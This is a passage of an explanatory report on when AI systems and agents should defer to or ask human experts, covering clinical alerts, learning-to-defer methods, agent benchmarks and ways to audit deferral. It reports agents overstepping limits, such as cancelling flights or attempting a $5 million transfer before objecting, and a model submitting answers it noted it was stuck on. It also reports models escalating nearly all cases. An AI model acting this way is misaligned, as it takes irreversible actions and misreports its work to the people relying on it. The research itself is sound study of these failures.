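The 97% mainly shows that doctors can't ignore a rule that blocks the prescription. The levels also cover different mistakes, so the table doesn't prove that turning a reminder into a warning would make doctors respond to it. But the hospital sent about 100 reminders for each prescription it stopped. It could check whether those few prescriptions were dangerous, move the reminders for the dangerous ones to a higher level, and retire the rest.

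New alerts don't always reduce attention. In April 2024, pharmacists at the same hospital corrected the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray, and alerts about the spray rose from between two and four a month to about 3,000 in May. The system stopped 22% of all flagged prescriptions in March, 40% in May and 33% in December. Doctors withdrew or changed 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions. Excluding the spray, the system stopped about 24% of flagged prescriptions over the year, so the new alerts don't seem to have made doctors ignore the others. Frequent alerts may do little harm if they are accurate and the correction is easy.

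Batching combines several alerts into one message. In a randomised trial of public health messages that Ancker and colleagues describe, each extra message per week cut recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. This supports sending fewer messages, but it doesn't show that people read a long combined message carefully. Batching suits routine information best. For example, one participant in the hospital interviews wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. Urgent alerts, such as those for suspected sepsis, can't wait for a daily summary.

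Silencing all repeat alerts is risky because clinicians accept some of them. When clinicians in New York had overridden the first reminder about a patient, they still accepted about 12% of the repeats. It is safer to silence a repeat only if nothing relevant has changed, as with U.S. Bank's 90-day rule in Section 6. Software that learns which alerts each doctor ignores, and then hides them, is also risky. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, says that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible. But if a doctor wrongly ignores a type of alert, the software will learn to hide that type too.

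### Deferral that plans for a tired expert

Learned deferral can also take into account that each case sent to an expert may make the next one harder. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called FALCON that does this. The method of Mou and colleagues in Section 2 adjusts to the expert's current accuracy but doesn't account for how deferring a case now will affect that accuracy later.

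Suppose a session has 50 easy cases followed by 50 hard ones. The model is right on 90% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The expert is right on 95% of the first 50 cases they review and 75% of the rest, whatever the difficulty. A rule that assigns each case to whoever is more accurate at that moment sends every case to the expert and gets 85% right. A rule that accounts for the expert's decline gives the easy cases to the model and the hard ones to the expert. It gets 92.5% right with half as many expert reviews.

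FALCON learns to plan in this way from the case itself and the number of cases the expert has already reviewed. The simulated expert's accuracy improves during a short warm-up, then declines as the reviews add up. In one example, it starts at 80%, rises to 95% and eventually falls towards 50%. Training rewards right answers over the whole session and penalises the system for sending the expert too many or too few cases. Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON was more accurate than earlier deferral methods on four sets of images when each method deferred the same share of cases. It also worked with simulated experts whose fatigue followed patterns that were not in the training data.

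The simulation makes planning easier than it would be in practice. It assumes that at any given moment the expert is as likely to get a hard image right as an easy one, that breaks within a session don't help, and that every case adds the same amount of fatigue. A real radiologist may find one difficult scan more tiring than ten simple ones.

FALCON also doesn't model distrust. A false alarm tires its simulated expert as much as a real case, and the expert never starts ignoring the system. Even a rested clinician may dismiss an alert that has been wrong 20 times in a row, so limiting the workload would solve only part of the problem. Until researchers test such systems with real experts, a hospital could try giving clinicians a break after a fixed number of cases and use cases with known answers to check whether their accuracy recovers afterward.

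## Do language-model agents know when to ask a person?

A rule outside the agent triggers the permission prompts in Section 9. An agent can also decide for itself that it needs help, and then ask a question, hand over the task or refuse to continue.

A classifier makes one choice per case, and if it defers, the expert decides. An agent may take dozens of steps to book a trip or repair a program, and its mistakes add up. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 67% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, even though every step would pass a 95% threshold.

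An agent can also ask a question without giving up the task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must choose the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time, but the person who set the task hasn't said what "in time" means. While the agent waits for an answer, it can still find each supplier's current quote and work out the full cost. The person supplies one fact instead of taking over the decision, so a question often takes less effort than a handoff.

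However, the formula in Section 3 is harder to apply because an agent often has no usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. The probabilities that a language model assigns to its next word are a poor guide to whether, for example, the user wanted an aisle seat.

### Eight models choose whether to act or escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models escalate at a sensible level of accuracy. They tested eight models, two from each of four families, on records of real decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

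Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a hint about how predictable it was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then made a prediction. In the second, it chose whether to implement that prediction or escalate to a person. The researchers compared cases with different stated accuracies and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

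This switching point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. In the Qwen family, it was 56% for the smaller model and 81% for the larger one, so size did not predict the result. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so on the fitted line they would escalate most cases even if their predictions were always right. These prompts included no costs, so no switching point was wrong in itself, but a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see its escalations fall sharply without changing its instructions.

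The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Overconfident models didn't always escalate the least. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy but was still among the most likely to escalate.

Next, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for acting. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

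| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The models that weren't told the costs couldn't know the threshold was 75%, so their scores partly reflect missing information. The fairer comparison is between the two rows with costs, where extra reasoning added 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so these gains are approximate.

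Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the chance of a mistake by its cost, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases on every dataset, including the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

Without the hint, the accuracy of the model's decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. If a mistake costs 50 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 98%, and an invented figure of 80% still leads to the right choice in most cases. If a mistake costs four times as much, the threshold is 75%, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught the model to apply the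 formula but not to estimate its own accuracy, which is the harder problem for most organisations.

The study treats the recorded human decision as correct, so *e* is 1 by definition. A model that disagreed with a bad loan decision would therefore count as wrong. Each task was also a single choice between two options. Newer models have replaced those tested, so the exact switching points matter less than how much they varied.

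### Noticing that a fact is missing

Agents more often go wrong because they don't notice that they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 database and software tasks that leading models could mostly solve and changed each one so that three to five facts were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one database question refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about these gaps.

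The table gives the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

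The agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each gap would ask about all four in a typical task only about 14% of the time. On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 36% of the gaps or solved more than 9.4% of the tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they fill gaps with confident guesses.

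The models failed in different ways. The two OpenAI models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Gemini asked broad or badly aimed questions on the database tasks. Claude often noticed a problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Newer models do much better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the public ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with a score of 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32, compared with 9.67 for GPT-5.4. The score is unlabeled but appears to be the percentage of tasks solved. The best models thus score close to what earlier models did when given all the facts. Some of the rise may come from changes in the testing, because the ranking now gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score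 of 38.33, while the text on the same page gives it 24%. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers may also have trained on similar ones.

Newer models still have trouble working out which facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated person knew facts missing from the records. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The two facts sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan.

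| | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Last plan unworkable, after up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't matter. Asking more questions was not enough on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 per task and learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

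The test is stricter than an ordinary conversation because the simulated person answers only questions about a specific vehicle, worker or other item. An agent learns nothing by asking whether there are any other constraints, though a real dispatcher would probably answer. But real people are less helpful than most simulations when a plan is wrong. When 19 participants played the person's part in 79 sessions, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. An agent that doesn't ask therefore can't count on the user to explain what went wrong.

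A good score on one of these tests does not reliably predict a good score on the other. GLM-5.3 Flash scores 56.33 in the HiL-Bench ranking, where tasks are nearly impossible to solve without asking, but it asked fewer than one question per planning task. An organisation should test an agent on the kind of work it will give the agent, with some facts deliberately removed.

Agents also seldom ask for information that will be useful later. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested eight agents that serve the same simulated user over many sessions. Giving them the user's standing rules raised their accuracy on later tasks by 62 to 77 percentage points. Yet the agents gathered few of these rules themselves, even when prompted or forced to ask.

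### Stopping before the damage is done

An agent that asks too late may already have done something it can't undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to act and when to refuse or ask, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, means it should refuse or ask. An agent passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

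The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should stop. Success on one version of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other, so a model that is better at completing tasks is not necessarily better at stopping when it should. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later models may do better, as they do on HiL-Bench.

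Agents went ahead without objecting in 20% of the cases where they should have stopped. In another 18%, they took no harmful action but didn't explain the problem, which leaves the user waiting. In 2.6%, they acted first and objected afterwards. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

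Two of the results suggest that the models were not weighing the consequences of a mistake. They refused or asked at about the same rate whether a task would change something (63%) or only required a report (62%). When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the information that should have stopped it.

### How often agents ask in everyday use

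Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table shows the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
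|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
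| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A well-judged agent would ask more on harder tasks, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The users' interruptions may be more revealing, because nearly a third supplied context or a correction, and Claude presumably should have asked first in some of those cases. A company could review a sample of such interruptions to find missed escalations, much as a bank reviews cases below its alert threshold.

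Experienced users approved fewer individual actions but stepped in more often. New users let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work. Claude itself classified the sessions, and almost all of them involved software, where people can check the results by running tests.

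Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* reports that escalation rates in customer service held steady from February 2025 to April 2026 as the company's customers used agents much more. Forkast's *The agentic enterprise beyond the survivorship bias* gives the rate as 32% and concludes that the agents weren't becoming more autonomous, but they may have taken on harder cases as they improved. Salesforce sells these agents and is reporting on its own customers, and a stable rate doesn't show whether the agents escalated the right cases.

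### Training an agent to ask

A company can state the costs of mistakes and reviews in the agent's instructions, which takes minutes. In the experiment with eight models, this helped mainly when the model also reasoned at length, and the benefit depended on a reliable estimate of accuracy.

Developers can also reward good questions during training. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 tasks from one domain at a time. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks in a set of 30 it hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that asking is partly a general skill.

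Leaving aside the final reward, these rewards favor asking a question if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, since 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. A hospital whose specialists are very busy would want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions to protect their time. It would also need training tasks with known gaps, which take a lot of work to make. Each HiL-Bench task went through five or six rounds of human review.

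Shaikh's stopping rule for the pair of models in Section 3 uses an estimate of the agent's chance of success. A separate program learns from past attempts how signs of uncertainty relate to failure, and it updates the estimate after each step. The simulation set penalties of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each further step. With these penalties, the formula in Section 3 gives a threshold of 75% at the end of the work.

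Earlier in the work, the best threshold was only 2% to 8%, because another step took little effort and would show more about whether the attempt was succeeding. A simpler rule, which compared only handing over immediately with finishing the job, handed over 68% of cases instead of 40% and got fewer right. The same reasoning applies to asking a person, as long as the agent's steps are reversible. An agent can search for flights while it is still unsure, but it should meet the full threshold before it cancels one. Shaikh's evidence comes mostly from simulation, though a first test with two sizes of a real coding model confirmed two of three predictions.

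Developers can also put fixed rules outside the model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in which the language model chooses whether to answer, ask for clarification or hand the customer to a person. Ordinary program code limits how many times the model may ask and enforces the rules for handoffs. Reviewers judged 89.5% of the system's sessions accurate, compared with 79% for the one it replaced. The new system also searched for information differently, so the rules may not explain the improvement. Cursor uses a separate classifier to check its coding agent's actions, and says that about 7% of chats with this check involve at least one interruption.

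### What developers say their models should do

Developers publish guidance on how they want their models to behave, but the guidance on asking questions is general. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions "when appropriate", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This was a guideline, the type of default that users and developers can most easily override.

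OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue their own idea of what benefits humanity. A model that is unsure what its user wants therefore has a reason to ask instead of deciding for itself. In October 2026, OpenAI replaced much of the Spec's detailed guidance with broader values, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

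A hospital or bank that uses language-model agents still has to state how much harm different mistakes would do, which actions need approval and who answers the agents' questions. An instruction to ask a person "when appropriate" doesn't specify whether an agent should interrupt a surgeon over a 5% doubt.

### The model's judgement or a rule outside it?

One argument for relying on the model's judgement is that many gaps come to light only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not explore the databases, its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore them. A rule that made every agent ask its questions at the start would have missed most of the gaps. An outside rule also can't easily detect that a word such as "quick" is undefined. The rise in HiL-Bench scores is good evidence that models can learn when to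 ask.

On a related policy question, Anthropic opposes requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It prefers ensuring that people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells an agent, but the evidence on approval prompts in Section 9 supports its argument.

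The best evidence for rules enforced outside the model is that a model can have the information it needs and still go ahead. This happened in most of the failures that arose during the work in *AgentAbstain*, and in many of Claude's failures on HiL-Bench. Models also differ so much in when they switch from acting to asking that an upgrade could undo a policy that existed only in the instructions. A limit in program code stays the same whichever model is running. In a Salesforce survey of 2,025 decision makers, setting escalation paths in advance was reported as one of the main factors in success with agents, though a vendor's survey is weak evidence of cause and effect.

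Few people want to rely only on a model's recognition of its own uncertainty or only on external controls. Anthropic describes that recognition as a complement to permission systems and human oversight. Irreversible actions are the obvious candidates for mandatory human approval. Anthropic estimates that they make up only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents, so requiring approval for them would produce about 80 requests in 10,000 actions. The system would have to identify those actions reliably, which is easier for a bank transfer than for an email containing an unintended promise. The rule also wouldn't help a planning agent that never learns when vehicle 1 has to be back, because the schedule can be changed until the vehicle leaves.

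## How can a model's deferral behaviour be evaluated?

A model that answers well may still be bad at choosing which cases to pass on, as the agent tests in Section 10 found. Testing a deferral rule therefore means comparing what the model did with each case with what it should have done. Every case falls into one of four groups:

| | Should have gone to the expert | Should have stayed with the model |
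|---|---|---|
| Escalated | Useful escalation | Unnecessary escalation |
| Not escalated | Missed escalation | Correctly settled |

An evaluator can fill in the rows from the system's log, but the columns require judgement. By the condition in Section 1, a case should go to the expert if the expert would get it right and the model wouldn't, as long as a mistake costs more than a review. When both would get it wrong, escalating uses a review without changing the outcome. An evaluator who counts every model error as a missed escalation will therefore blame the rule for errors the expert would also have made.

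Single cases can also be misleading. If a model escalates a case at 60% confidence and its answer turns out to be right, the escalation was unnecessary only in hindsight. Escalation counts become informative over hundreds of cases.

### Two models with the same answers

Suppose two models diagnose the same ten patients and give the same ten answers, seven of them right. Both have an average confidence of 70%, so on average both are perfectly calibrated. They differ only in which answers they are confident about.

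| Case | Models' answer | Expert's answer | Confidence of model A | Confidence of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Right | Right | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 4 | Right | Right | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 5 | Right | Right | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Right | Wrong | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 8 | Right | Right | 0.50 | 0.60 |
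| 9 | Wrong | Right | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Each model defers its least confident cases first. Three measures describe the results at each deferral rate:

- Error on kept cases = model's mistakes on kept cases ÷ number of kept cases
- System accuracy = (model's right answers on kept cases + expert's right answers on deferred cases) ÷ all cases
- Total cost = *W* × final mistakes + *R* × reviews

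With the costs from Section 3 (*W* = 400 and *R* = 20), the results are:

| Cases deferred | A: error on kept cases | A: system accuracy | A: total cost | B: error on kept cases | B: system accuracy | B: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 1,200 | 30% | 70% | 1,200 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 80% | 840 | 37.5% | 60% | 1,640 |
| 4 | 0% | 90% | 480 | 33% | 60% | 1,680 |
| 6 | 0% | 80% | 920 | 25% | 70% | 1,320 |
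| 10 | – | 80% | 1,000 | – | 80% | 1,000 |

When each model defers four cases, model A sends the expert both of the cases that only the expert gets right (7 and 9). Model B keeps both of those cases, and none of its four deferrals helps. Model A and the expert together do better than either alone, but an organisation using model B would do best by sending every case to the expert.

The best possible rule would defer only cases 7 and 9, at a total cost of 440. Model A's total is 40 higher because two of its deferrals led to reviews that changed nothing. No real rule can reliably reach 440, because that would require knowing in advance whether the model or the expert would be right. The organisation should also compare its rule with the two simplest alternatives, deferring nothing and deferring everything.

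The risk–coverage curve plots the error on kept cases against coverage. It does not include the expert's errors. For model A, the error on kept cases is zero at both four and six deferrals, but system accuracy falls from 90% at four to 80% at six because the expert gets case 6 wrong.

### Summing up the curve in one number

To compare methods across all thresholds with a single number, researchers usually use the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to the mistakes the model is most confident about. It proposes dividing the number of mistakes among the kept cases by the number of all cases, instead of only the kept ones. The area under the resulting curve (AUGRC) is the average risk, across thresholds, that the model gets a case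 wrong and the mistake goes undetected.

In the example, AURC is 0.08 for model A and 0.41 for model B, while AUGRC is 0.07 for A and 0.19 for B. Model B's mistake on case 9, its most confident answer, accounts for about 70% of its AURC. Moving that mistake from first to second in the confidence ranking would lower AURC by 0.10, but moving a mistake from ninth to tenth would lower it by only 0.01. Either move would lower AUGRC by 0.01. Traub and colleagues found that switching between the two measures substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

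Either area is less useful to a hospital that has already chosen its threshold, because the hospital will operate at only one point on the curve. It should look at the error, accuracy and cost at that point.

### Calibration where it matters

Calibration matters most close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, a model that reports 0.99 confidence when its true accuracy is 0.96 will keep the case, as it would if it were well calibrated. Testers can measure overconfidence near the threshold by taking the cases just above it and subtracting the model's actual accuracy from its average confidence.

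Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time, so the threshold is 0.90, and 400 cases have a confidence between 0.90 and 0.92. Suppose also that the model is right on 336 of them, or 84% (its true accuracy in this band is plausibly between 80% and 88%). Acting on the model's answer then costs 64 per case on average, while escalating would cost 40, so the rule wastes about 9,600 on these cases. This loss might not be visible in the average over all cases.

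The expert's accuracy must be estimated just as carefully. In the ten-case example, the expert is right on 80% of all cases. Using 80% for *e* gives a threshold of 0.75, so Model A would also defer case 6, and the cost would be 900. But the expert is right on only three of the four hardest cases. Using that 75% instead lowers the threshold to 0.70 and the cost to 480.

### The answers nobody sees

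All these calculations used a table with both the model's and the expert's answers for every case, which a working system never produces. When the model settles a case, nobody learns what the expert would have said, and when it defers one, the organisation may not learn what the model would have answered. The correct answer may also be unknown, since doctors don't biopsy a mole that the system has called harmless.

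Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat this as a problem of cause and effect, like judging a drug when each patient either took it or didn't. They separate two situations. In the easier one, the organisation can run the model on deferred cases as well, which costs little for an image classifier. It then has both answers on every deferred case and can calculate the effect of deferring directly:

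effect on deferred cases = expert's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them.

For model A with four deferrals, this is 75% − 25%, or 50 points. System accuracy rises by only 20 points, because the model defers four cases in ten. Reports usually give the system figure, which makes a rule that defers few cases look unimportant. In one test by Palomba and colleagues, on photographs labelled by ordinary people, the expert was 26.5 points more accurate than the model on the 10% of cases deferred, but system accuracy rose by less than three points.

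On a set of galaxy images, the expert was less accurate than the model on deferred cases at every coverage below 70%. At 80% and 90% coverage, the expert seemed more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Evaluation is harder when the model's answers on deferred cases are unavailable. A vendor may refuse to disclose them, or each answer may be a long piece of work by an agent that nobody wants to run twice. The reverse problem arises when a hospital where doctors used to decide everything wants to know what they would have said about the cases the model now settles. With several experts, more answers are missing. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) points out that even when the true outcome of every case is known, the errors of the experts nobody consulted generally stay unknown.

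### Auditing a random sample

The most reliable remedy is to have experts review a random sample of the cases the model decided without deferring. Banks' below-threshold tests in Section 6 cover only cases near the threshold, while a random audit draws from all cases below it.

The number of audits depends on how rare the misses are. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* audits is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

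*p* = 3/*n*,

which is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after a clean audit. To show that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, an organisation therefore needs about 3,000 audits with no misses. At £17 a review, that is £51,000. If the audit finds one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the organisation needs some 4,700 audits to support the same claim.

Good systems can easily fail such a test. If the true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, there is only a 22% chance that 3,000 audits will find no errors. If the true rate is about 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to 74%. A sample of 3,000 also supports a claim only about the whole patient population. To make the same claim about each of five patient groups, a hospital needs 15,000 audits.

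The miss rate also depends on its denominator. In the DERM example in Section 1, the model missed 2 cancers among 397 settled lesions, which is 0.5% of settled cases but 3.3% of the 60 cancers. To show that a model misses fewer than 3% of cancers, the hospital needs at least 100 confirmed cancers with no misses. At a base rate of 6%, it would have to follow about 1,700 referrals to a definite diagnosis.

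An organisation can save effort by auditing more heavily where it expects misses, as long as it records each case's chance of being audited. Suppose it audits 10% of settled cases near the threshold and 1% of the rest. Each miss found near the threshold then represents an estimated 10 misses, and each one found elsewhere represents 100. Three misses near the threshold and one elsewhere give an estimate of 130, but 100 of those come from a single case, so the organisation still needs to audit enough cases away from the threshold for a reliable estimate.

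### Comparing cases at the threshold

Near the deferral threshold, the model and the expert should be about equally good choices after accounting for the cost of review. The organisation can therefore assign some of these cases to one or the other at random and compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups of cases similar, so a difference in accuracy must come from who decided or from luck. About 680 cases in each group give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy.

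Palomba and colleagues consider random deferral impractical or unethical. That objection is strong when randomisation could take a dangerous case away from a doctor. It is much weaker when randomisation is limited to a narrow band of cases near the rule's cutoff for deferral, and weaker still if it can only add a review.

An alternative that doesn't require random assignment is regression discontinuity, which compares cases that fell just on either side of the threshold. A case at 0.899 goes to the expert and a case at 0.901 stays with the model, yet the two are nearly alike, so any jump in accuracy at the threshold measures the effect of deferring there. If the expert is right on 94% of cases just below the threshold and the model on 91% just above it, the jump is three points. With *R*/*W* at 0.05, a review is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by at least five points, so this organisation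 is deferring slightly too many cases.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- Without the handoff, accuracy would change smoothly across the line, for the expert as well as for the model. Experts who try harder when they know a case is deferred break this assumption, as the wildlife experiment in Section 7 suggests they may. The data can sometimes show that the assumption is false but can never prove it true.
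- One case's result doesn't depend on whether the system defers others. Queues and tired reviewers break this one.
- The organisation knows the true outcome on both sides of the line, and at least the order in which the model ranked the cases.

Even when the assumptions hold, the result applies only at the threshold. On synthetic data, Palomba and colleagues found a negative effect where the system deferred too much and a positive one where it deferred too little, as the theory predicts. On the four real datasets, most of the estimates were too uncertain to be useful, partly because few cases lie close to any one threshold. The method could be useful to a bank with millions of payments, but a single clinic would learn more from an audit.

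### Why simulated experts flatter a system

Much of the research in Section 2 tested deferral with simulated experts, because real ones are expensive and rarely label thousands of cases. The researchers then have to decide how good each simulated expert is, and at what. In their study of ten synthetic experts, Ramgolam and colleagues explain that this balance is critical, because the system rarely defers if the experts are too weak and the classifier becomes redundant if they are nearly perfect. Choosing experts between these extremes is a sensible way to test whether a method works at all, but it means that the experiment starts from a situation in which deferral can help.

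Evaluations sometimes simulate expert errors even when they use real labels. Duy and colleagues built three experts from people's actual answers to a set of photographs, then added artificial errors so that each expert knew only four of the ten classes. For tests on hate speech, Mou and colleagues made the expert's accuracy follow three preset curves over time, each of which crossed the classifier's accuracy at least once. Such crossings favour methods that track the expert's accuracy, but the accuracy of real moderators may never cross the classifier's.

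When the expert is simulated, the largest distortion probably comes from assuming that people and models find different cases hard. Suppose a model defers 100 images, half of which it would have classified correctly. A simulated expert with 90% accuracy on all images would add 40 correct answers. If the deferred images are blurred or unusual, a real expert might get only 65% right and add 15. A simulated expert also answers every time and isn't swayed by the model's suggestion.

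The replay of real answers in Section 2 showed that simulations don't always exaggerate. But it used everyday photographs, and Mou and colleagues say that tests with real clinicians or moderators are necessary before any high-stakes use.

### What a realistic test includes

A test with real reviewers should give them the same number and mix of cases, and the same on-screen information, as they would have in practice. Otherwise it measures reviewers who are fresher and more suspicious than those who will do the job. Because staff change, the test should also include some reviewers whose decisions were not used to train the model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a theoretical study, lists missing labels, changes in experts' behaviour and limits on their availability as outside its analysis, but a hospital will face all three problems.

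The test cases should include some from new places and equipment. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-lesion model largely on images taken through a dermatoscope, the magnifying lens that specialists use, and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, a score that gives rare and common diagnoses equal weight, fell from 74% to 55%. Calibration got worse, and so did selective coverage, the share of cases the model could safely keep. Its ability to rank cases, which the AUROC measures, held up comparatively well, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC could have missed most of the decline.

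Evaluations should report results for each subgroup separately, because deferral can help one group and not another. On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that handing cases to the expert raised accuracy by up to 26 points for male patients. For female patients, the gains were smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that the system benefits men but not women, which goes further than the evidence. A gain that isn't significant may still be real, and the right test is whether the two gains differ. The result is still a good reason to compare subgroups, and to collect enough cases from each for a reliable comparison.

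### From old records to a randomised trial

Organisations usually test a deferral system in four stages, which become more expensive and more convincing.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The model runs on past cases with known outcomes | Ranking, calibration and cost at each threshold | Performance on current cases, and how reviewers react |
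| Silent running | The model scores live cases, but nobody sees the scores | Number of escalations, and calibration on current data | How reviewers do when they see only deferred cases |
| Staged release | The model settles a small share of cases, which grows if audits go well | Misses, waiting times and overrides in real work | Whether the system caused any change in outcomes |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients, reviewers or clinics use the system | The effect of the whole system on outcomes | Which part of the system was responsible |

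Silent running should be used for more than a quick technical check. For a few weeks, experts still decide every case while the model also answers, so the organisation has both answers for every case. It should save these records because it will not have both answers for every case again once the model starts settling some of them. The records provide the best available estimates of *e* and *m* for the same cases, although reviewers may behave differently once they know that the easy cases no longer reach them.

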